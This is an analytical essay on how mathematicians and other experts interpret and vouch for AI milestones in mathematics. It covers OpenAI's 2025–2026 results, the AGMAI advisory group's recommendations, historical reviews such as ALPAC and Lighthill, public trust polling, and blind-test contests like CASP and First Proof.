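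Bloom's case is more useful because his criticism was about what AI could do. In October 2025, he publicly corrected OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems, and in May 2026 he called its unit distance proof "surprising and impressive". Again using invented numbers, a severe critic might praise 60% of true milestones and 5% of lesser results. Her praise would raise a listener's belief that a result is a milestone from 50% to 92%, compared with 75% for the ordinary expert. Bloom may not be that severe, but his correction shows that he will contradict OpenAI in public when he thinks it is wrong, which is what a listener most needs to know.

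The companies also apply tests of independence. Sébastien Bubeck explained OpenAI's refusal to accept Levent Alpöge as a co-author by saying, according to Gizmodo, that he "could not consider Levent to be an independent academic". This was a fair description of Alpöge, who has worked for Anthropic since 2024, but an odd objection from OpenAI, whose own employees would have been part of the collaboration. Bubeck also asked Tristan Buckmaster why he would ruin his career, and later apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words". Buckmaster had published his account anyway. An expert without a permanent post might not have dared to, and the exchange would then have stayed private.

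Formal independence is easier to arrange than to demonstrate. Gowers and Wood, for example, now belong to AGMAI, an advisory group that takes no payment but says it formed after OpenAI approached some of its members.

### A profession with something to lose

Mathematicians could also be biased against AI. Machines could take over the work they have trained for since their teens, which gives mathematicians a reason to hope that the machines are less capable than they look. That hope can affect their judgement as easily as a grant can. Gowers has openly said he felt relief over the unit distance result, which shows that even an expert who works on machine mathematics can have such feelings.

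People at the start of their careers have the most at stake. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed graduate students and postdocs because most of the public comment had come from Fields medallists, AI companies and established professors. They received 268 anonymous answers from almost 60 institutions, all before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. About 70% of respondents had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said that the speed of AI was reducing their motivation to do research, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected academic posts to become harder to get.

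These figures may be too gloomy for the profession as a whole. The three students had planned to survey only their own department at MIT, but the questionnaire spread from university to university, so worried people may have been more likely to answer it. The 70% figure is also easy to misread. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reproduces part of the question, which asked whether the probability of continuing in academic mathematics had changed. Someone who went from 95% to 90% would count towards the 70% without planning to leave.

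The survey shows that young mathematicians have a lot at stake, but not that they misjudge AI. Detecting a bias would require comparing their assessments of particular results with what those results turned out to be. More than half of those who use AI in their research dislike using it, yet about 17% of all respondents, or some 46 people, pay $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT. This suggests that young mathematicians don't underrate AI. The subscribers may be paying because they fear falling behind, but they would hardly fear that if they thought the tool was useless.

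Most of the trusted interpreters are established professors, so AI threatens their students' jobs more than their own. They may still worry about their standing, or about the future of a subject they love.

The profession shows some signs of bias against AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* quotes Bloom, who drew up his top-ten list after seeing some mathematicians "grow dismissive" of Erdős problems once AI had solved a few. If people think less of a problem whenever a machine solves a similar one, no machine can ever impress them. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) described OpenAI's manuscripts as "purporting to contain solutions" and brought up the lawsuits against the company in its first sentence, though the lawsuits have no bearing on whether the proofs are correct. "Purporting"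 was reasonable a day after the release, when few people had read the hundreds of papers, but readers would have learned little about the papers' quality from the statement.

Experts' forecasts of AI in mathematics have mostly been too low, but a wish to protect their profession may not be the reason. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters, most of whom had no mathematical career to protect, gave AI an even lower chance of Olympiad gold than the experts did. Unexpectedly fast progress explains both errors without any bias. The 25 Fields medallists who signed the declaration had as strong a motive as anyone to belittle the models, but they wrote that AI could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

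A threatened profession may gain by exaggerating the threat. A department that wants money to adapt to AI has a stronger case if AI looks overwhelming, and so does a campaigner who wants to slow the companies down. *AI in mathematics 2026 from assistant to top researcher* (2026) discloses that its author, a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid, volunteers for a group that wants to pause AI development. Readers who knew only that he was a mathematician might have expected him to understate AI's abilities, but the disclosure lets them allow for an interest in making AI look powerful.

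In *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026), Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol tries to find out how mathematicians' circumstances affect their opinions. He asks colleagues what they think about AI and where they stand in the profession and the economy. He says it isn't a rigorous survey, and since the answers are public, somebody who depends on an AI company for money may prefer not to fill it in.

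## When interpreters become advisers and representatives

In May 2026 Melanie Matchett Wood helped explain the unit distance proof and pointed out that OpenAI's model had failed to credit earlier work. In September she became one of nine mathematicians advising OpenAI on how to publish a large batch of new results. She was still as good at reading proofs, but people now also had to trust her to influence the company without becoming attached to its plans. The nine, who had not been elected, also hoped to represent the interests of mathematicians in general.

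### Explaining, endorsing, advising and representing

An expert explains a result by saying what it states and how the proof works. Other specialists can check her explanation, and somebody will usually notice a bad one. If she adds that the result is important, she is endorsing it. Listeners then depend on her taste as well as her knowledge, and any reason she has to please the company matters more.

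An adviser helps the company decide what to do and may learn things she has promised to keep confidential, which makes her public comments and silence harder to interpret. If she says nothing about a new proof, she may have found it dull, as an outsider might, or she may have read it in confidence. If she praises how the company published it, she is partly judging her own advice.

A representative speaks for other people, and mathematical skill doesn't give anyone the right to do that. The people she represents have to choose her, or at least have a chance to tell her what they think. A brilliant geometer could describe a proof accurately and still be wrong about what most geometers want from AI companies.

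Failure in one of these roles doesn't undo success in another either. If the nine had given OpenAI terrible advice, Wood would still have been right about the missing credit.

### From Leiden to the Fields medallists

Mathematicians began speaking to AI companies as a profession in June 2026, with the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The declaration warns that AI is straining the system for reviewing proofs, that models often fail to cite the work they draw on, and that AI could upset the profession's incentives. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that the mathematicians behind it feared companies would pick problems that show off their models but matter little to mathematics. The declaration recommends that mathematicians disclose their use of AI and credit earlier research, and it supports independent funding.

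Ulrike Tillmann, vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, endorsed the declaration, and three months later she too was advising OpenAI. Daniel Litt told Gizmodo that the declaration was timely and echoed many of his own thoughts (*A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*).

The 25 Fields medallists wrote their statement in September, during the week when OpenAI and Tristan Buckmaster were arguing over the Navier–Stokes proof. Tao regretted that they had no time to consult colleagues as widely as the Leiden authors had. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. In their account, solving a famous problem used to be a measure of understanding because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. A company that wants only the answer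 can skip all of this. The medallists warned that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

The medallists were speaking within their field when they described what models can do in mathematics. They also know at first hand how mathematicians train students and absorb ideas. But their claim that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics is a value judgement, and mathematicians disagree about it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum. Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others solve problems mainly in order to understand. He thought the medallists came close to telling the problem-solvers, including himself, that their temperament was wrong.

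Gowers also disclosed that he had contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, early access to some models (usually a few days) and free use of the Pro versions, but had never taken money from the company. He pointed out that AI's success had hurt his research, because his group had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models had now proved theorems without those insights.

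Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports that over 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week. This is good evidence that the medallists were not a small faction. But the signatures don't record how many people read the text and disagreed, so they can't show what share of the profession the medallists spoke for.

On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president about the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) argued that mathematicians can see independently, perhaps better than other scientists, how worrying the speed of development is. Mathematicians can vouch that AI's progress in mathematics is real and not company hype, but whether AI endangers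 humanity depends on many things outside their expertise.

Tao supported the letter but was ineligible to sign because he had collaborated with the AI industry. The eligibility rule protected the signatories from accusations of serving AI companies, but it also excluded some of the people who knew the systems best.

### How the advisory group came about

Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the idea for the group began with OpenAI's response to the medallists' statement. The company approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, but they agreed with OpenAI to set up an independent body instead and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on Tao's blog on 21 September. The members were François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil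 Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Wood.

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group and helps with its computing, legal work and communications. Members are unpaid. Hairer says that nobody else joins their conversations, and that they have signed nothing limiting what they say in public beyond "the obvious confidentiality requirements". The group offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly, but has no power over what a company does.

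These rules cover money and control better than selection. OpenAI chose whom to approach first, and those people helped choose who came next. Gowers and Wood had both written favourably about the unit distance proof in May. But the group were not all admirers, since Hairer had signed the medallists' statement ten days earlier.

On the same day, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. The group's first task was to advise on releasing these results. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* that OpenAI said the group would not be responsible for advising the company on how to pace its internal progress in mathematics.

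### What the group asked for and what it got

The group gave that advice anyway. Its recommendations of 29 September, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), open with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, which other scientists can't use. The rest is advice for companies that continue this testing.

The group's nine members had asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. They say that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, meaning more than supported any alternative, but perhaps fewer than half. The respondents were also self-selected. Still, the replies gave the group a better claim to speak for other mathematicians than its members' reputations did.

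If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the group wants the usual procedure of a preprint, a journal submission and talks. Its new rules are for results that nobody yet understands. Under these rules, a company should publish such a result as soon as possible, then pay for people to work out what it means, without directing them.

OpenAI released its results a week later, on 6 October, and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The 722 papers formed 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the release's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

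| The group's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Refused. OpenAI says it is important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics |
| Say how many problems of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Statistics on the number of problems attempted, about 4,000 in all |
| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | Ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing used; the model is just "an internal frontier model" |
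| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, with rules for revisions and citations, while it looks into community-hosted alternatives |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible, and state clearly which are not formalized | Lean code for many of the proofs, more to follow, and a warning about the rest |
| Search the literature for related ideas, cite them, and write readable papers | A commitment to better citations and exposition in future releases |
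| Fund human understanding through existing non-profit institutions | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to come |

OpenAI rejected the request the group had put first but at least partly met most of the others. The count of attempts was probably the most useful concession, because it lets readers calculate a success rate. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Willison (2026) had complained that it did not report how many problems it had spent money on without success.

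OpenAI says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, the model used the equivalent of about 32 hours for each problem it solved (3 × 4,000 / 372). That is still very little for a research problem. But the total of 4,000 doesn't show how many of the failures were as hard as the successes, which is what the group had asked about.

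Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI says most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. For nearly all of the results, outsiders had no summary of the reasoning to check this against, because the ten summaries cover fewer than 3% of the 372 groups.

OpenAI had only a week to act on the final recommendations, although it had been consulting the group before then. The group had asked for results to come out as soon as possible, so it could hardly object to speed alone. But it had also said companies should improve citations and writing before a release rather than leave that work to mathematicians. OpenAI's commitment to do better next time suggests it knew these papers fell short.

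### The argument over taking part

Two weeks before the release, Hairer had set out his reasons for joining. OpenAI had been publishing important results with what he called "abject levels of scholarship", and he thought mathematicians could not complain about this if they refused to say how to do better. Refusing to talk to the companies, he argued, would not stop AI from affecting mathematics, and would make it easy for OpenAI to portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". He had also just signed a statement calling on the companies to address these issues urgently, so he felt it would be hypocritical to back out when one of them offered to talk.

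He acknowledged that nine people could not be a representative sample of mathematicians, that the companies could ignore their advice, and that whatever the group said would upset a sizeable part of the profession. He also thought it "very naïve" to believe that the companies would not spin the group's words for publicity.

Jérôme Buzzi, replying under Hairer's post, doubted that advising the companies was useful. If the companies had cared about academic standards, he wrote, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help meet them. OpenAI did employ mathematicians, and had just reported how surprised they were. They could have told the company that papers should cite earlier work, but they could not supply the standing of nine eminent outsiders.

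The Association for Human Mathematics made the objection more forcefully on 7 October. It argued that OpenAI had claimed to derive its legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the group's central position. It called publishing over 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", and said mathematicians should stop working with the company. The association blamed OpenAI and did not criticise the nine. But its argument counts against taking part, because OpenAI could not have relied on the group's standing if the group had not existed.

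OpenAI's statement on 6 October was milder than the association implied. The company wrote that it had consulted the group and "drawn on their advice", and linked to the recommendations. It did not claim that the group had approved the release, but did not mention that the group had asked it to stop. It defended testing internal models on mathematics without saying who had objected, so a reader who didn't follow the link would probably have assumed that the advisers were content.

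The association also had difficulty representing mathematicians as a whole. It wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", and rejected OpenAI's view that the release advanced the subject. But some mathematicians, such as Roman Sauer, admired at least a few of the results.

Both sides would have preferred OpenAI not to run these tests. They disagree about whether to help a company do properly something they think it should not do. Helping makes sense if the company would go ahead anyway, and OpenAI had already released major results in August and early September without the group. Refusing makes more sense if the company needs outside approval enough to change its plans to get it. OpenAI wanted advisers, but it had ruled out advice on pacing from the start, which suggests that it would have gone without them rather than stop the tests.

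### Who turned out to be right

Hairer's warnings soon came true when OpenAI ignored the first recommendation and cited the group in a way that made the release look better. His hope that the advice would improve publication also came partly true. OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts a week after the group asked for it, though it had given no such figure in August. The timing makes it likely that the group had some influence, but OpenAI might have disclosed the number anyway, since Willison and others had raised the same point and the company had published success rates for the unit distance problem in May.

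Nobody can test Hairer's claim that a refusal would have given OpenAI a publicity victory, because the group did not refuse. Hairer was also convinced that mathematicians could emerge more united, whereas Gowers had worried that they might become "bitterly divided". So far, Gowers looks closer to the truth. By 7 October, one association was urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI while nine of the best-known members of the profession were advising the company.

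The medallists had complained of rushed solutions and mass production, and the October release, with hundreds of papers and three retractions, confirmed their complaints. Their larger fear, that mathematics will lose its supply of students and ideas, will take years to test.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, had predicted in a reply published by Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that ideas of proof and understanding have always changed, and that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. Something like this happened after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, when several people began writing guides to it. But the medallists had also said that AI's ideas would need willing mathematicians to develop them. Nguyen expects enough of them to volunteer, but a few guides to the most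 famous theorem of the century don't show that anyone will do the same for the hundreds of other papers.

The group had addressed its recommendations to all companies, and the Riemann proof was also an early test of whether the others would follow them. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic formalized the whole proof, as the group had advised, but he released it without a readable paper and left others to explain it.

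## How far experts change what the public and policymakers believe

AGMAI's mathematicians probably had some influence on OpenAI, but only on how it published its papers. Experts who comment on AI milestones also speak to the public and to governments, but their influence there is easy to overestimate because news reports name them so often.

It takes different evidence to show that an expert was quoted, that people believed the expert, and that anyone acted differently as a result. A search can confirm that OpenAI, Scientific American and Ars Technica all carried Timothy Gowers's comments on the unit distance proof. Finding out whether readers believed him would require comparing people who read his comments with similar people who didn't. Showing that he changed a decision would require naming the decision and giving some reason to think it would have gone differently without him.

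Public funding is a good place to look for such decisions because it leaves records. Twice in the 20th century, a public body asked experts to assess a branch of AI research, and many people have blamed the experts' reports for the years of reduced funding that followed.

### Machine translation in 1966

By 1963 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins (1996), a historian of the field, lists the other members in *ALPAC*: a psychologist, two linguists (one of whom soon left), an AI researcher, and two people who had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. The members therefore knew the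 subject well but no longer had translation projects of their own to defend.

In *Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966), the committee accepted that machine translation research could merit public support if it was intellectually important, or if it might soon save money or meet a practical need. The committee decided that the funding agencies had mostly been paying for practical benefits, so it judged the work on that basis and found little practical need for it. For example, the US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

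The translations were also poor. ALPAC printed four systems' versions of a Russian article on space biology. One system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and two others gave both meanings of a Russian word, "onion/bow". In a test of physics texts, people reading raw machine output were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Georgetown University's project had human editors correct the output, but this took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

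ALPAC concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect", but it supported computer-made glossaries and other aids for human translators. In a statement printed at the front of the report, Pierce also proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The academy had asked him for the statement because it feared that agencies reading only the report would cut off that research too.

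According to Hutchins, the 1966 ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and made an interest in machine translation "almost shameful". But he adds that people can exaggerate its effect. Four of six university projects had ended or lost their funding before the report appeared. Washington's and Michigan's ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, while Georgetown's received no funding after 1963. The other two outlasted the report, with Wayne State's continuing until 1972 and Texas's until 1975. The report may have done more to discourage new projects, but that effect is hard to measure because it would mean counting proposals that were never written.

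Hutchins thinks ALPAC was right about the quality of the translations but wrong to consider only the needs of American scientists and agencies, since businesses needed translation too. In *Machine Translation*, he dates the revival of research to the 1980s. ALPAC had said only that useful machine translation was not coming soon, and for some years it was right. The public and other scientists took it to mean that machine translation was hopeless, which was wrong, since people now use their phones to translate foreign menus.

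### Lighthill's two months

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more AI grant applications. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an independent report from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), Lighthill said his task was to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and asking questions. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Agar mentions an expenses estimate of 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

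The council had invited Lighthill, who was eminent in another field, to assess AI, which was trespassing by Ballantyne's definition. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill had named many authors but cited no specific papers.

Lighthill divided the field into three parts. One was automating particular tasks, such as recognising printed letters, and another was modelling the brain and nervous system on computers. He saw respectable progress in both. The third, between them, was research on what he called robots, which included programs that played chess or talked about toy blocks as well as machines with cameras and arms. Researchers hoped this work would unite the field, but Lighthill thought it was failing.

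Lighthill blamed the "combinatorial explosion". For example, a program that can take any of ten steps at each point has to consider ten billion sequences after ten steps, and a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further. He observed that programs succeeded only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about the particular problem. He wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever". He also cited ALPAC's finding on machine translation and said that no later development had shaken it. A reader who counted the two reports as separate verdicts on machine translation would therefore have counted much of the same evidence twice.

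The council published the report with several replies. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the research Lighthill condemned had a clear scientific aim of its own, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill. Donald Michie of Edinburgh, who led much of the work under attack, was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty.

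According to the introduction to its online edition, Lighthill's report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme did not come until 1982. That year Needham, who had backed Lighthill, helped write a review that recommended strengthening Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

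The report's effect on funding is harder to establish than this account suggests. Agar found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it quite a strong one. If the council already expected an unfavourable verdict, it may have influenced Lighthill as much as he influenced it. A funder that wants to spend less on a field can use a famous outsider's report to justify the cuts, and people may later blame the outsider for cuts the funder would have made anyway. To rule this out, a historian would need to know what the council planned to spend before it approached Lighthill.

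Lighthill's forecasts were better than his reputation among AI researchers suggests. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He correctly doubted both claims. But he also dismissed two things that ordinary phones now do. He called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach" and said that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted".

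Lighthill's more important mistake was to expect that researchers would succeed by specialising, and in mathematics by watching more closely how mathematicians prove theorems. Gowers's group at Cambridge was trying to do roughly that when language models overtook it. Scientific American reports that the model behind the unit distance proof had been trained for general reasoning, the kind of generality Lighthill had found so discouraging.

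Lighthill had refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, so he did not rule out the models of 2026. But a council deciding whether to fund basic research needs to consider benefits that may take fifty years to arrive, so his advice to it could be poor even if he was right about the next 25 years.

### How a correction becomes a verdict

Journalists often broaden an expert's judgement when they report it. Nelson (1967), who covered the ALPAC report for *Science*, quoted its conclusion accurately and gave the committee's narrow definition of machine translation. He also wrote that the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower", an image that readers were probably more likely to remember than the definition.

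Thomas Bloom pointed out that the solutions GPT-5 had "found" to ten Erdős problems were already in the literature. Soon afterwards, in October 2025, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg went well beyond this finding in her column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025). She began by saying that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier", and called the blunder the latest sign of this.

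Olson's conclusion depends on several claims that Bloom's correction did not establish. Bloom showed that the ten solutions were not new, which meant that OpenAI's staff had misdescribed them. He did not show that GPT-5 was incapable of new mathematics, because finding old papers doesn't test that. Even if GPT-5 was incapable of it, later models might be able to do it.

Olson also blamed the model for a mistake people made, writing that it had "regurgitated" the answers "as its own". Mehtaab Sawhney, the mathematician whose search started the episode, recalled that the model "just told me there was a reference".

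She had some reason for scepticism. If a company's leading scientists can mistake a literature search for a discovery, readers should be slower to believe their next announcement. But the scientists' mistake is little evidence of what their models will be able to do. Seven months later, another OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. A reader who had concluded from the column that such results were far off would have been badly prepared for it.

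Coverage also goes further than the experts when the news is good. After the unit distance proof, NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, said that AI was competing for "the highest intellectual honours humanity has to offer" and that education and policy could not keep up. It quoted Ansh Mehra, an AI educator, who found the speed "a little scary". Several of the mathematicians who had checked the proof had been more cautious. Later results fit NDTV's reading better than Olson's, but at the time NDTV had no better grounds than Olson did.

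### Whom the public trusts

Technology executives are quoted about AI more often than scientists from the fields where it has succeeded. CARMA, a company that analyses media coverage, found that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk continued to dominate media attention to AI in the first half of 2026. CARMA distinguishes media visibility from influence and trust, and opinion polls support the distinction. Few Americans have confidence in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's best interests (Ludwig 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, Pew Research Center). Most do trust scientists to do so, although fewer than before the pandemic (Kikuchi 2026, *Americans' confidence in scientists*, Pew Research Center).

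On these figures, a mathematician should have an advantage over a chief executive. But the public doesn't trust all scientists equally. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 and found that they trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they worried that AI scientists' research was having dangerous unintended consequences (ScienceBlog, *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*).

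People generally trust scientists but distrust AI scientists, so their trust in a mathematician who comments on AI could depend on which group they put her in. If so, an interpreter who joins an AI company might lose some of the public's trust as well as her independence. The polls don't test this, because they measure trust in whole groups.

Politics may also affect how people receive a mathematician's comments on AI. A nationally representative survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI is not a polarised issue in the United States, but that supporters of different parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. The same comment might therefore persuade some voters more than others, even though they hold similar views about AI.

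All these questions are about motives. People may trust a scientist to mean well and still doubt that she knows what AI will do next. They may also believe a company's claim about its product while distrusting its intentions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. These results show strong public demand for outside checks, but they don't show that the public would believe whoever carried them out.

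Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than thirty countries, reports that AI experts and the general public have very different expectations of what AI will do to employment, the economy and healthcare. The gaps would be small if people simply adopted the experts' views, so they are one sign that experts have limited influence. But many people may never have heard those views, and others may have heard them and decided that experts will benefit more from AI than they will. The gaps are also only indirect evidence about how the public responds to mathematicians or biologists, because these were experts in AI.

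### Measuring whether a comment changes minds

An experiment could measure how much an expert's comment changes what people believe, which polls of trust can't do. Suppose researchers give 2,000 people a short, neutral account of the unit distance proof, and half of them, chosen at random, also read Gowers's opinion that it is a milestone. Everyone is then asked whether AI can do original research. If 40% of those who read only the account say yes, compared with 46% of those who also read Gowers's opinion, the comment has probably changed some minds. The estimated effect would be six percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about four. With only 200 people, the margin would be about 14 points, and the same result would be very weak evidence of an effect.

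Two more groups would make the experiment much more informative. One could read Gowers's words attributed to an OpenAI executive, to show how much of the effect came from the speaker. The other could read both Gowers and a second mathematician who disagreed with him. The disagreement might cancel the effect, or it might leave people less certain than if they had read no expert.

The researchers should also ask about the proof and the future of AI separately. If Gowers's comment made people more confident that AI will soon cure diseases, they would be extending his authority well beyond his field. A follow-up a month later would show whether the effect lasted. These figures are invented, and research on climate change or vaccines might not predict the real ones well, because people have heard from experts on those subjects for decades and many have already taken sides.

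Some evidence comes from people's explanations of their own beliefs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts about the Millennium problems, the remark by Demis Hassabis that persuaded Dan Mayland failed to persuade many panellists. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute influenced at least one of them. But people can't always say accurately what persuaded them, and professional forecasters pay far more attention to such remarks than most newspaper readers do.

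### Tracing influence on governments

ALPAC and Lighthill could influence decisions directly because the bodies that controlled the money had asked for their advice. Most of the mathematicians who spoke out in 2026 had not been asked. The 42 Fellows who wrote about the danger of AI, for instance, addressed the president of the Royal Society, who can pass on their concern but doesn't make laws. Their letter and the profession's declarations are evidence of what mathematicians wanted, but their influence on governments is an assumption until someone can identify a decision they changed.

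Hearings and official reports show whom officials consulted more clearly than who influenced them. Suppose a parliamentary report on AI cites company executives forty times and mathematicians five times. The executives clearly had more access, but not necessarily more influence. The committee might have cited them only to reject what they said, or relied on one mathematician for its main recommendation. A better measure of influence would be to check which witness first proposed each recommendation and whether it was already in an earlier draft.

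Company leaders have an advantage even when officials don't trust them, because an official who wants to know how many attempts a proof took usually has to ask the company. AI researchers outside the companies know better than number theorists what to ask, but neither can make a company answer.

Timing makes expert influence especially hard to trace in a year like 2026. An official who began to take AI more seriously in late November had probably heard that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and may also have read a mathematician's explanation of why that mattered. The proof alone might have changed the official's mind. A change of plans in the spring, after Daniel Litt admitted that he had underestimated the models but before the most famous results arrived, would be stronger evidence of expert influence.

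The public record may also not show who influenced whom. Lighthill's report looked independent when it appeared in 1973, but letters in his private papers later showed how the council had steered him. Agar published an account of the letters in 2020.

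## How evaluation bodies can build trusted interpreters

Evaluation bodies test AI systems, or assess claims about them, independently of the companies that make them. If people are to rely on their interpretations of AI milestones, these bodies need a better procedure than the one behind Lighthill's report. Several organisations have tried better procedures.

People had good reasons to believe Thomas Bloom about the unit distance proof. He knew the problem, gave his reasons in print, had been right in public before, and had contradicted OpenAI when it was wrong. An organisation can recruit experts who already have standing in their field. It can publish every referee's report, which would show its reasoning more fully than most individuals do, and it can build a longer record because it outlasts its members. Willingness to contradict a company is the hardest quality to build. Rules can protect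 members who speak out, but outsiders can't tell whether members will do so until a company makes a claim that should be contradicted.

### Proteins with hidden answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take years. In 1994 the biologist John Moult and colleagues started a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), to test how well computers could predict protein shapes. Every two years, laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have found but not published, or will soon find. Teams send in predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. The assessors see a number for each team instead of its name.

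To score a prediction, they calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four figures. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) If the percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 89.5. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and Moult regarded scores around 90 as comparable with experiment.

Science magazine's *"The game has changed"* (Service, 2020) reports that the organisers worried about cheating because AlphaFold's result was so good. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, set an extra problem, a protein whose shape his own laboratory had failed to find in ten years. Nobody could have leaked the answer to DeepMind because it was still unknown. AlphaFold's prediction let his group make sense of its X-ray data within half an hour. The test that José Penadés gave Google's co-scientist was much weaker,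 because the system had received most of the answer in an earlier paper.

Moult told *Nature* that "in some sense the problem is solved" (Callaway, 2020, *'It will change everything'*). The words "in some sense" are easy to drop, but CASP had measured only how accurately AlphaFold predicted the shapes of a particular set of proteins. It had not tested whether anyone could now explain how a protein reaches its shape, or could design a drug for it.

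CASP works because experiments supply an answer key. Nobody could have run such a contest on the unit distance problem, which had no known answer to hide. But mathematicians often prove results months before publishing them, and in 2026 some of them built a contest around their unpublished proofs.

### Ten lemmas and a week

The First Proof project began with ten lemmas, small theorems that help to prove larger ones. Eleven mathematicians released them on 5 February 2026, kept their own proofs secret, and gave everyone about a week to find proofs. They wanted to regain control of a story that technology companies had been telling, according to *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026). They had some success. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, published in Silicon Reckoner, reports that the press could for once cover an AI mathematics project that industry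 had not sponsored, and that the tone of several articles was markedly different.

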